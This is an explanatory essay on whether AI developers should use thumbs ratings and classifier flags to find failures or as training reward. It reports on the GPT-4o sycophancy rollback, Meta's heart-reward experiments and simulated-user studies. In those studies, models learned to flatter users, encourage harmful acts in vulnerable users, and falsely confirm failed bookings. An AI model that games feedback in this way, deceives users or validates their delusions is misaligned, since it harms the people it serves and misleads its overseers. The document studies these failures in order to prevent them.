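# Using flagged conversations and user reports to find AI failures rather than as reward

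## User reports and the two uses developers make of them

Millions of people use AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and some of their conversations go wrong in ways that nobody tested for before release. Developers learn about many of these failures through user reports. A *user report* is any deliberate signal from a user that something went wrong, such as a thumbs-down, a written complaint or an abuse report. Developers also run automatic classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, over the same conversations. A *flag* is the mark a classifier puts on a suspicious conversation.

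Developers can use flagged conversations and user reports in two ways. They can convert them into a score and train the model to raise it, or they can use them to find out what is going wrong and decide separately how to respond. The second use has a long history outside computing. In the United States, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System collects reports of side effects, and officials investigate when a side effect is reported more often than usual for a particular vaccine. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same arrangement for AI, in which people affected by a system report their experiences, an administrator aggregates the reports over time, and patterns in them lead to action.

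### One thumbs-down, two paths

In a hypothetical case, a woman asks an assistant how long she has to return boots she bought online, and it answers thirty days. She replies that fourteen days is the limit on the shop's page. The assistant repeats thirty, and she presses thumbs-down.

Suppose the developer uses ratings as a reward. Its software stores the assistant's last reply with a label of 0 for the thumbs-down (a thumbs-up would be 1) and adds the pair to a large dataset. The developer uses this dataset to train a second model to predict the rating that any reply would get, and that prediction becomes part of the score that training pushes the assistant to increase. The label doesn't record the reason for the complaint, so the problem with the boots is lost. Training might raise the score by making the assistant check the date of its source, but it might also do so by making the assistant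 give way whenever a user objects, whether or not the user is right. Giving way like this is a form of *sycophancy*, which means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests.

Suppose instead that the developer uses the thumbs-down only to pick out the conversation for a person to read. The reviewer sees that the assistant relied on an outdated page and stood by it after being corrected. As Dai and colleagues point out, one bad exchange doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong with the system, so the reviewer looks for others. If forty turn up, on shop policies, visa rules and bus timetables, the developer has a failure that it can name, trace to a cause and try to repair.

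Some evidence suggests that the content of a complaint is worth this trouble. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise their answers with and without access to the user's feedback. The revisions that used feedback resolved the problem significantly more often. Language models acting as judges often preferred the worse answer to the corrected one. Part of the data was synthetic, built so that the right answer was known, but the result suggests that automatic grading cannot simply replace what users write.

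### Who produces the reports and flags

Thumbs ratings come from ordinary users, usually without an explanation. Users also write abuse reports, sometimes through the same button. On ChatGPT, OpenAI tells them to press thumbs-down, choose "Select an issue" and then "Safety or Legal concern". Flags come from the developer's software. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes the company's classifiers as Claude models prompted or fine-tuned for the task. Several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for one kind of harm. OpenAI also uses classifiers, along with blocklists and hash-matching (comparison with the digital fingerprints of known files). Trained staff then assess the flagged account or conversation in context, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*.

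User reports and classifier flags catch different failures. The conversation about the boots breaks no rule, so a classifier for policy violations would be unlikely to flag it. A user who asks for help with a fraud and gets it has no reason to report the conversation, so a classifier may be the only way to detect it.

An "abuse report" can be a complaint about the model's output, such as a reply that encouraged someone to hurt himself, or a complaint about another person. OpenAI accepts reports of the second kind about shared conversations, forum posts and GPTs, the customised chatbots that other users have built. A complaint about the model is evidence of a fault that training or engineering might fix, while the usual remedy for a complaint about a person is action against an account.

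Some conversations call for both remedies. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a ChatGPT conversation in which a user wanted a message rewritten to ask someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The assistant had earlier warned against asking for money, but then wrote the message. Using the message to mislead someone would count as human misuse under OpenAI's policies, but the assistant's reversal is the model's own behavior.

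A user who presses the button cannot tell whether the developer will use the report to investigate failures or to train models. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that when a user gives a thumbs rating, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years, separated from the user's ID, and may use it for analysis, research or model training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that OpenAI may train on a rated conversation even if the user has opted out of training in general. These terms allow both uses, so a developer that uses reports only for investigation is restricting itself more than its terms require.

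### How a rating becomes a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as a loop. The developer gives the model a prompt, the model writes responses, and the developer's system rates them. An update to the model then makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The rating is called the *reward*. It normally combines several *reward signals*, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight on each one affects how the trained model behaves.

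Training needs far more ratings than people can supply, so developers train a model to supply them. A *preference model* learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt in which a person has marked the better one. It gives each reply a number *r*, and the standard formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

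If the two numbers are equal, the probability is one half; if A's number is higher by 2, it is about 88%. Fitting the preference model means adjusting its numbers until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made. The fitted model can then score replies that no person has seen.

A thumbs rating applies to a single reply rather than comparing two, so developers handle it a little differently. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on the chat characters in Meta's apps, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a separate classifier for most of the user signals they studied, each estimating the probability that a reply will draw a particular reaction, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, also from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one for the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about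 one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so they raised the share of replies with hearts to a tenth of their million training examples. They then used the predicted probability of a heart as a reward signal, alongside others for helpfulness and safety.

### Testing a new version

One way developers usually examine a new version before release is to run an *evaluation*, a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring rule that measures one behaviour. Because the prompts stay the same, developers can compare scores from different models. In a large example from its alignment research blog, OpenAI took roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats that users had volunteered. It had each of five recent models write a new final reply to these conversations, then graded the replies in 19 categories of misbehaviour and safety problems.

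In an *A/B test*, the developer randomly assigns live users to the current version or the new one and compares how the two groups behave. Nie and colleagues typically gave each group 10% of traffic and read the results after a week. Because assignment is random, a difference beyond chance comes from the model rather than from who used it. The differences can be small in absolute terms. When Han and colleagues tested the version they had trained most strongly to earn hearts, about 1,280 replies in a million received a heart, compared with 1,000 for the baseline, a 28% rise.

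### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Meta used hearts as a *proxy* for user satisfaction, which cannot be measured directly. This was a reasonable choice, since users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in the second week. But people tended to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one.

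Training on the heart signal made the model say goodbye more often. Han and colleagues built three versions that differed only in the weight on that signal. The share of replies containing "bye" was 0.72% at a weight of zero, 2.0% at 0.1, and 2.8% at 0.3. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, mostly when the user's message was unclear. Hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and 28% at 0.3, while helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%.

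*Goodhart's law* is the name for this tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. The link between farewells and hearts already existed in the baseline, where it did no harm. In this experiment, the damage grew with the *optimisation pressure*, which is the degree to which a process pushes a model towards whatever scores well on a measure, including ways of scoring well that miss the measure's purpose.

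The usual training metrics may not show the problem. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues in which, once training had moved a model far enough from its starting point, the reward kept rising while quality by a separate standard fell. Checks built to catch such failures can also miss them. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training on legal questions with a reward based only on surface features lowered accuracy on all 16 tasks, and to zero on nine of them. A diagnostic score that shared features with the reward ended up near its maximum for answers that were almost all wrong. No developer would knowingly ship a reward nearly that crude, but the paper concludes that a check must be independent of the thing it checks, and that is the main reason for wanting to keep user reports out of training.

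### Training, choosing and learning

User reports can play three roles in a developer's work, and "using feedback" may refer to any of them.

*Training on a signal* makes it part of the reward, so it affects the model directly and very often. Han and colleagues ran about 10,000 training steps of 128 examples each and kept the best of four candidate replies for each example. That works out to about five million scored replies across their three objectives.

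*Choosing by a signal* means using it to decide which finished version to release, without making it part of the reward. Han and colleagues recommend this as well. Across ten versions, the average predicted heart score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during A/B tests. They therefore propose blocking any release that would lower the predicted score, provided that other checks on safety and factuality apply too. Ten comparisons put much less pressure on a model to score well than five million do. The title of the Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* refers to this difference between training against a test and using it to check a finished model. Some pressure remains, however, because a developer that keeps releasing whichever version people rate best is selecting for whatever earns ratings. The two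 uses can also combine, as they did in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

*Learning from a signal* means using it to decide where to look for failures. Sheahan had AI judges search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse, then assess whether the assistant had caused it. Conversations with such a decline were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. Sheahan writes that user sentiment was "not treated as a goal or optimization target". This applies only to one signal in one project, and OpenAI's terms still allow it to train on thumbs ratings.

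*Discovery-only use* permits learning and rules out both training and choosing. In practice it forbids a developer to do any of the following with user reports or flags:

- put them in the reward, whether directly or through a model trained to predict them;
- use them to pick the replies that the assistant will learn to imitate;
- count them in the score that decides between versions, including the thumbs-down rate in an A/B test.

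The item about imitation covers a use of user signals that already occurs in practice. Nie and colleagues concluded that their models of user signals were unsuitable as a direct reward, because training exploited the models' biases. They still used the thumbs-up model to help choose replies for the assistant to imitate. The system generates several candidate replies to a prompt, scores them, and trains the assistant on the best, with predicted thumbs-up as one of the scores. This puts less optimization pressure on the signal than direct reward does, but the signal still shapes what the assistant learns to say.

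Under these limits, a developer may still have staff or software read, sort, group and count reports. It may investigate a jump in the *report rate*, the share of conversations of a given kind that users report, and withdraw a version because of what it finds. It may correct a source, rewrite an instruction, add training examples that show the right behaviour, or build an evaluation whose scoring rule rests on its investigators' own judgement of what went wrong. Anthropic may also use flagged conversations to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its usage policy. This is compatible with discovery-only use as long as those models do not supply the assistant's reward or help choose its next version.

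Most of these remedies end in a change to the model, which developers will judge by some test. It is therefore uncertain how much it helps to use user reports and flags only to learn about failures, and not as a reward. The open questions are whether developers can find and repair the failures that matter this way, and whether they avoid the optimisation pressure of a reward or reintroduce it through the tests and fixes based on the reports.

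## What happens when user feedback becomes the reward

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward and had also relied on users' reactions when deciding to release the update. Discovery-only use is meant to prevent failures of this kind.

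### How the update became sycophantic

OpenAI tests many small changes to its training separately and then combines them into a single update. The April update included changes involving user feedback, memory (the details ChatGPT keeps about a user between conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

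Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback sometimes favours the more agreeable reply, so the ratings probably amplified the shift. OpenAI called this an early assessment and said only that each change may have contributed. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

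Adding a ratings signal can make training favour flattery even if the primary signal stays the same. As a made-up example, suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the ratings signal scores the flattering reply 0.5 higher. With weights of 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.1 on ratings, the honest reply scores 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.22 higher overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.02 lower, so training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI did not give the actual weights.

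Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI regarded this as a possible safety problem because people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a simpler explanation. It reports that the teams that investigated the update concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But the new reward may not have been the whole cause. The article also reports that OpenAI went back to its March version, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included the March one. If the thumbs reward was new in April,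 something else had already been making the model sycophantic. It's also unclear how new the reward was, because OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described thumbs ratings as part of how the company normally teaches its models to behave. The case is good evidence that ratings contributed to the problem, but it doesn't establish how much.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI's evaluations of the update before release, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, as did A/B tests with a small number of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one candidate, known internally as HH, had stood out in these tests because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back the next day.

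Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before release told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific the concerns were. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection.

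OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec discouraged the behaviour and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The company therefore had to weigh good metrics against an impression that nobody had measured. It relied on the metrics because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call".

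User reactions did harm both as a reward, where they helped make the model more agreeable, and as an A/B test result, where they gave OpenAI a reason to release it. The test was not an independent check on the training, because both depended on whether people liked the replies. Removing ratings from the reward would not have been enough, because the same test could still have favoured a model that some other change had made just as flattering.

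### How users helped to reveal the problem

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It spent the next two days watching early use and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

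Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was lavishing unearned praise on them and calling them geniuses. One person asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The people who complained loudly may have differed from the average user in the A/B test, but their complaints were still more informative than the test's favourable averages because they described what the model was doing wrong.

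The complaints also came late, after many of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users had tried the new model. To get some of this information earlier, OpenAI planned to add an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers test a model and comment on it before launch. It also promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI did not announce that it would stop using ratings as a reward. In its first statement, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. A better proxy might help, but a longer-term one isn't guaranteed to be safe. HH had done well on both immediate preference and daily return, and people may return to a model because it flatters them.

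### Training on simulated users

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its case cannot isolate the effect of using ratings in training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) could isolate it in an earlier experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained models on feedback from simulated users and observed how the models' behaviour changed.

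They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe. It held conversations with simulated users, which were themselves language models, and these rated its replies. The researchers labelled the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones. They then trained the model using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that needs only good or bad labels, like those from thumbs ratings, rather than comparisons between replies. The new model held further conversations, and the cycle continued until ratings stopped rising. The experiments drew on about 128,000 opening situations in four settings where the researchers expected trouble:

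- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs or committing violence, and rated replies highly if they got it. The trained model encouraged them and sometimes explained how to do it.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but users could not see this. The trained model told them that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
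- In conversations about whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, users who went ahead had a good experience at first and gave better ratings afterwards. The trained model left out the risks and made users more likely to go ahead.
- In political conversations, users liked agreement. The trained model agreed strongly with them, even when their opinions were extreme.

The original model behaved well almost all the time, except in some of the conversations about trying something harmful. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

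In these first runs, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour. This is unrealistic for the therapy setting, because many real people would prefer a difficult truth to encouragement in a bad habit. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, only some of whom were easily influenced. Background details in each conversation suggested either that the user was gullible and dependent on the chatbot or that they made their own decisions, so the model could tell the two groups apart. Even when just 2% of users were easily influenced, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving appropriate advice to the rest. It still did so when the details did not describe the easily influenced users as gullible.

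The model could respond differently to different people, so encouraging a vulnerable user did not lower its ratings from the other 98%. If it had been forced to give everyone the same answer, that majority would have outvoted the vulnerable users. Users are easier to exploit in this way than paid raters because they reveal a good deal about themselves in the conversation they are rating, while the model usually knows nothing about a paid rater.

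This makes the damage hard to see in an average. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the harmful models often scored no worse than the original, and the difference disappeared when only 2% of users were easily influenced. An A/B test that averages over all users could miss the same behaviour, since most of them would get a good assistant.

The researchers tried two ways of preventing the harm. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when such examples made up 75% of the data, but it did improve the models' scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Second, they had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead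 began steering users away from booking, which was harder to detect.

These early results show what such training can do, but not how often it happens in commercial assistants. The researchers designed the settings so that bad replies could earn good ratings, and they acknowledge that the setup for advice about harmful actions was unrealistic. The models were small by current standards, although the effect also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. No real users took part. Williams and colleagues argue, plausibly, that their conclusion holds if only a small minority of real people give feedback of this kind. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on real human raters' judgements led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions.

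The booking setting also shows a limit of using feedback only to find failures. Keeping ratings out of training would stop training from favouring the false confirmation, but a user who believed the booking had gone through would have no reason to report a failure.

Users can also rate responses insincerely to manipulate a model that developers train on their votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a few users can do this, and describes planting false information with only a small volume of malicious feedback.

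### The case for training on feedback

Paid raters follow a developer's guidelines and may not want what the product's users want. User ratings cost almost nothing to collect and come from the tasks people actually bring to the assistant. Han and colleagues give these reasons for their work at Meta, which is valuable evidence because they tested the trained models on real users.

Their moderate version, with a weight of 0.1 on predicted hearts, is the better argument for using feedback as reward. It received 9.7% more hearts without the repetitive goodbyes of the more heavily trained version. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 19%. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although the same person may have sent several. The 28% gain at the higher weight is much more certain.

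In return, users mainly got a more cheerful assistant. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing accurate replies from inaccurate ones, and it tended to mark down replies that rightly refused a request. Filtering the training data barely reduced the bias against refusals, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to counteract it. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions.

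Meta's experiment was nevertheless better controlled than OpenAI's update. Only the weight on hearts varied, so the researchers could see what each increase made worse. They also suggest counting the heart score only when a reply already scores well for helpfulness, a stronger safeguard that they had not yet tried. A goodbye could then earn the reward only at the end of a conversation. This suggests that developers can limit the damage from a user signal if they know what to measure. OpenAI was not measuring sycophancy in April 2025, which is partly why it was a problem.

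Hearts record only approval, but users often explain in their next message what was wrong with a reply. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether such explanations make better training material. They had a language model find users' reactions to previous replies in two collections of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. They then trained small models in several ways. One used only whether the reaction was positive or negative. In the others, a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrote replies that users had disliked, either from scratch or using the user's complaint, and the small model learned to imitate the new replies.

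The team tested the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions written by people, and on 500 WildBench questions, which are longer, more complex and taken from real conversations. These are the average scores for Vicuna-7B, one of the small models, trained on WildChat. Higher is better on both tests, but their scales differ.

| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
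| Positive and negative reactions | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| Disliked replies, rewritten from scratch | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Disliked replies, rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaints gave the best result on MT-Bench and the worst on WildBench. A second model, Mistral-7B, improved greatly on both tests with either kind of rewriting, but it did much better on WildBench without the complaints (51.7 against 31.8). Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes follows them less closely. Training on positive and negative reactions alone had mixed results. Some of the positive reactions praised a model for helping with something it should have refused.

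Poor labels may explain part of this. The researchers checked their automatic method against conversations they had annotated in full. Only 61% of the messages it identified as feedback were feedback, and it found only 36% of the feedback they had marked. The experiment therefore tested feedback that software extracts from ordinary conversation, and a developer with a thumbs-down button would have cleaner data.

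The revision experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that automatic judges often miss the improvements that feedback produces. A grader that could see the complaint checked whether each revision had dealt with it. On real conversations, access to the feedback raised the success rate from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. For the cases where only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, the researchers showed both revisions to a judge that could not see the complaint. The judge chose the successful revision in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's.

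This could explain some of the earlier study's disappointing results, but probably not all of them. Liu and colleagues also used a scoring model to compare the rewritten replies directly. The model scored the reply written with feedback higher only 19% of the time when it wasn't given the complaint, and 48% of the time, or about even, when it was. GPT-4 also graded both benchmarks in the training experiment, so a bias in its grading would have to explain why feedback appeared to help on one and hurt on the other.

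The newer work also has weaknesses. Don-Yehiya and colleagues only had models revise individual replies; they expect the benefit to carry over to training but did not test this. Their grader also agreed poorly with a human annotator about whether revisions had resolved real complaints. The agreement score was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 on the synthetic examples. The evidence that feedback helps is therefore strongest where the researchers had introduced the error themselves and knew the correct answer.

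They also had to discard about half of the real feedback because it expressed a personal preference rather than pointing out a fault. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given useful feedback for that conversation, but a developer would not want every later pasta recipe to be vegan. A reward built from unfiltered reactions would include many such cases.

The amount of detail in the feedback also mattered. On the synthetic examples, telling a model how to correct its reply raised the success rate by 9 percentage points for the large model and 32 for the small one. Telling it only that something was wrong raised the rate by 3 and 10 points, respectively. A thumbs-down gives about as little detail as that. A reviewer can use everything in a written complaint, and can also reject the complaint if the user was mistaken. But when ratings are used as reward, a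 model can learn from far more of them than a team of reviewers could read.

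## Which failures users report and which they do not

A developer that relies on user reports will learn a lot about some failures and almost nothing about others, because users decide which conversations a reviewer sees. A man who gets the wrong train time from an assistant finds out at the station and may complain. If the assistant instead gives him a false but flattering account of a quarrel with his sister, he may thank it. The second mistake is likely to remain an *unreported failure*, one that users do not notice, do not mind or do not bother to report.

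### How reporting changes what reviewers find

Bayes' theorem gives the size of this effect. Let P(report) be the report rate across all conversations, and P(report | failure) the report rate among conversations that contain a particular failure. The share of reported conversations that contain the failure is then

P(failure | report) = P(failure) × P(report | failure) / P(report)

P(failure) is the share of conversations in a random sample in which a reviewer would find the failure. By Bayes' rule, the failure is P(report | failure) / P(report) times as common in reported conversations as in a random sample. Reading reports finds the failure faster than reading at random if users report it more often than they report conversations in general, and slower if they report it less often.

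Suppose 200 out of 1,000,000 conversations contain a particular failure, and users give a thumbs-down to 20% of those and 1% of the rest. There will be about 10,000 thumbs-downs, 40 of them for the failure. A reviewer who reads 1,000 conversations at random will find 0.2 cases on average, so she will usually find none. If she instead reads 1,000 conversations that got a thumbs-down, she will find about 4, or twenty times as many.

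Now suppose that users like the failure and report it only 0.2% of the time. Reviewers who read 1,000 thumbs-downs would find about 0.04 cases on average, a fifth of what they would find in 1,000 random conversations. Hiring more reviewers would hardly help, because there is about a two-in-three chance that none of the 10,000 thumbs-downs contains the failure.

A developer can easily count how often users report conversations in general. But it can't tell from the reports alone what share of a particular failure's cases users report, because that requires knowing how many cases nobody reported. A problem with few reports may be rare, or it may be common but something users like.

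### Failures that users rate highly

There is good evidence that users like some failures. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Claude might undermine people's ability to think and act for themselves. They call a person disempowered to the extent that his beliefs are inaccurate, his value judgements are not authentically his own, or his actions conflict with his values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, which takes three forms:

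- *Reality distortion potential* means that the assistant could leave the user with false beliefs. In severe cases, it confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information.
- *Value judgement distortion potential* means that the user hands moral judgements to the assistant, for example by asking whether he is a good person.
- *Action distortion potential* means that the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on his values, such as what to write to a partner.

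The researchers analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. One model screened out conversations unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, although this is a lenient test with only four levels.

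Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, by Anthropic's estimate. Moderate or severe potential of some kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

To see what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025, sampling about 43,000 for each full month. They compared the overall thumbs-up rate, 79.8%, with the rates for conversations that had moderate or severe potential for harm and for those with signs that the harm had occurred, such as expressions of regret.

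| Kind of distortion | Thumbs-up rate where there was potential | Thumbs-up rate where there were signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgement | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Action | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

The exception for reality distortion makes sense because people who have adopted a false belief don't usually know it is false. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were under surveillance or had a divine identity, and the users built on each confirmation. Most of those who acted on such beliefs still expressed belief in them rather than regret. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, the same kind of behaviour that OpenAI had to withdraw from GPT-4o.

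Users who had sent messages Claude drafted for them were more likely to notice the mistake. Some came back to say the words had not felt like their own. But a developer learns about this only if the user comes back and says so, and many people who regret a message probably never do.

Sometimes someone other than the user has the most reason to complain. Potential reality distortion most often concerned what somebody else was thinking or feeling. If Claude tells a woman that her boyfriend is a narcissist, she may find the answer helpful, while he never sees the conversation and can't report it.

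### How far the ratings can be trusted

These results don't show that thumbs-downs are a worse place to look for disempowerment than a random sample, because users may rate such conversations unusually often. By November 2025, about 1 in 20 rated conversations showed mild reality distortion potential, compared with about 1 in 60 in the December sample. Sharma and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates, because people choose whether to rate. But if the gap is even roughly right, thumbs-downs could still contain more of these conversations than a random sample would. The study shows nothing as extreme as the invented example, in which thumbs-downs contain only a fifth as many.

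Timing may also explain part of the difference in ratings. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from about 74% in late 2024 to about 83% in the second half of 2025, and disempowerment potential became more common over the same period. Conversations with disempowerment potential would therefore be concentrated in months when ratings were higher overall, so comparing them with the baseline for the whole period could exaggerate how much users liked them in particular. The same pattern appeared within every subject area, so a shift in topics probably doesn't explain it.

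Each rating covered a whole conversation, so it is hard to know which reply the user liked. The researchers also could not see how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. But as they argue, if users had noticed and disliked this behaviour, the ratings should have shown it.

A developer therefore needs to examine positive ratings as well as negative ones, but reading thumbs-ups at random is inefficient. With a baseline thumbs-up rate of 79.8%, even a failure that every rater liked would be only 1.25 times as common among thumbs-ups as among all rated conversations (1 / 0.798). It would make more sense to start with thumbs-ups in areas where approval is a poor guide, such as relationships and health, and have software pick out suspicious cases to review.

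A developer shouldn't expect a general quality score, such as its own preference model's, to catch disempowering replies that users like. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 synthetic prompts designed to elicit such replies. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as the replies overall, though the automatic grader was noisy and the test may have missed an effect.

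### Why users give up without reporting

People also don't report many of the failures they notice and dislike. For *Feedback by Design* (2026), Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, a different team at Adobe and Johns Hopkins University, interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot goes wrong. Eleven were experienced users at technology companies and universities. The other five, who included schoolteachers and retired people, mostly used chatbots for things like medical questions and language learning.

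Much of the feedback they discussed consisted of corrections made during the conversation, not reports to the developer. But someone who doesn't bother to correct the assistant probably won't report the problem to the developer either. The researchers identified four barriers to good feedback, and each tends to hide a somewhat different kind of failure.

They call one *common ground*. Ten of the 16 participants complained that the assistant lost track of what they were trying to do. When restating the goal didn't help, they often started a new chat, tried another company's assistant or did the work themselves. The developer then sees a conversation that stops, much as it would if the user had got what he wanted.

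The barrier of *verifiability* is the effort it takes to check an answer. One participant said an assistant would invent one or two out of five papers it offered. Others admitted that when they were short of time they only skimmed answers or copied them without checking, which means they can't report any false citations they missed.

*Communication* is a barrier when people can see that something is wrong but can't explain it. Explaining was especially hard for visual work, and one participant struggled to describe how a chart should be laid out. *Informativeness* is a barrier when users give little detail. Most of the experienced participants said they would often just repeat the request, which shows that something went wrong but not what.

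Users had little patience. One stopped giving feedback if the assistant got basic things wrong more than twice, and another abandoned a task after 15 or 20 minutes. A third said they probably wouldn't try a task again after learning that it took seven attempts. This last response is particularly hard for a developer to detect, because tasks people no longer bring to the assistant don't appear in any sample of its conversations.

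The inexperienced users were especially likely to give up, because they didn't know they could give feedback. Five people are too few to estimate how common this is. If it is common, failures that mainly affect newcomers will have low report rates even when newcomers notice them.

The same team built an interface called FeedbackGPT that let users comment on particular passages, compare versions side by side and get help wording a complaint. Twenty people each completed one writing task with it and another with ordinary ChatGPT. With FeedbackGPT, 91% of feedback specified what to change, compared with 66% with ChatGPT, and feedback messages averaged 585 characters, compared with 242. People did not express themselves significantly more clearly, and nine of the 20 felt that the burden of providing the right feedback was still on them.

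Better tools could therefore make reports more useful to a reviewer. The experiment doesn't show that the tools would lead more people to report, since the participants had agreed to spend at least 20 minutes on a task that required feedback. Tools of this kind also wouldn't help with failures that users like.

### How often users give feedback

Published rates of explicit feedback are low. *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark built from interactions with an AI assistant, counted 65 dislikes in 40,000 sampled sessions, or 0.16%. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, where users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 0.6% of turns, covering 2% of conversations. These rates use different units and come from different groups of users, so we can't use them to determine which product had happier users.

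Reports can be useful even when the overall report rate is low. At an overall rate of 0.16%, a failure that users report 2% of the time will be about twelve times as common among reports as in a random sample. Low rates matter most for rare failures, because 200 cases of such a failure would produce only four reports, which might be too few for anyone to notice a pattern.

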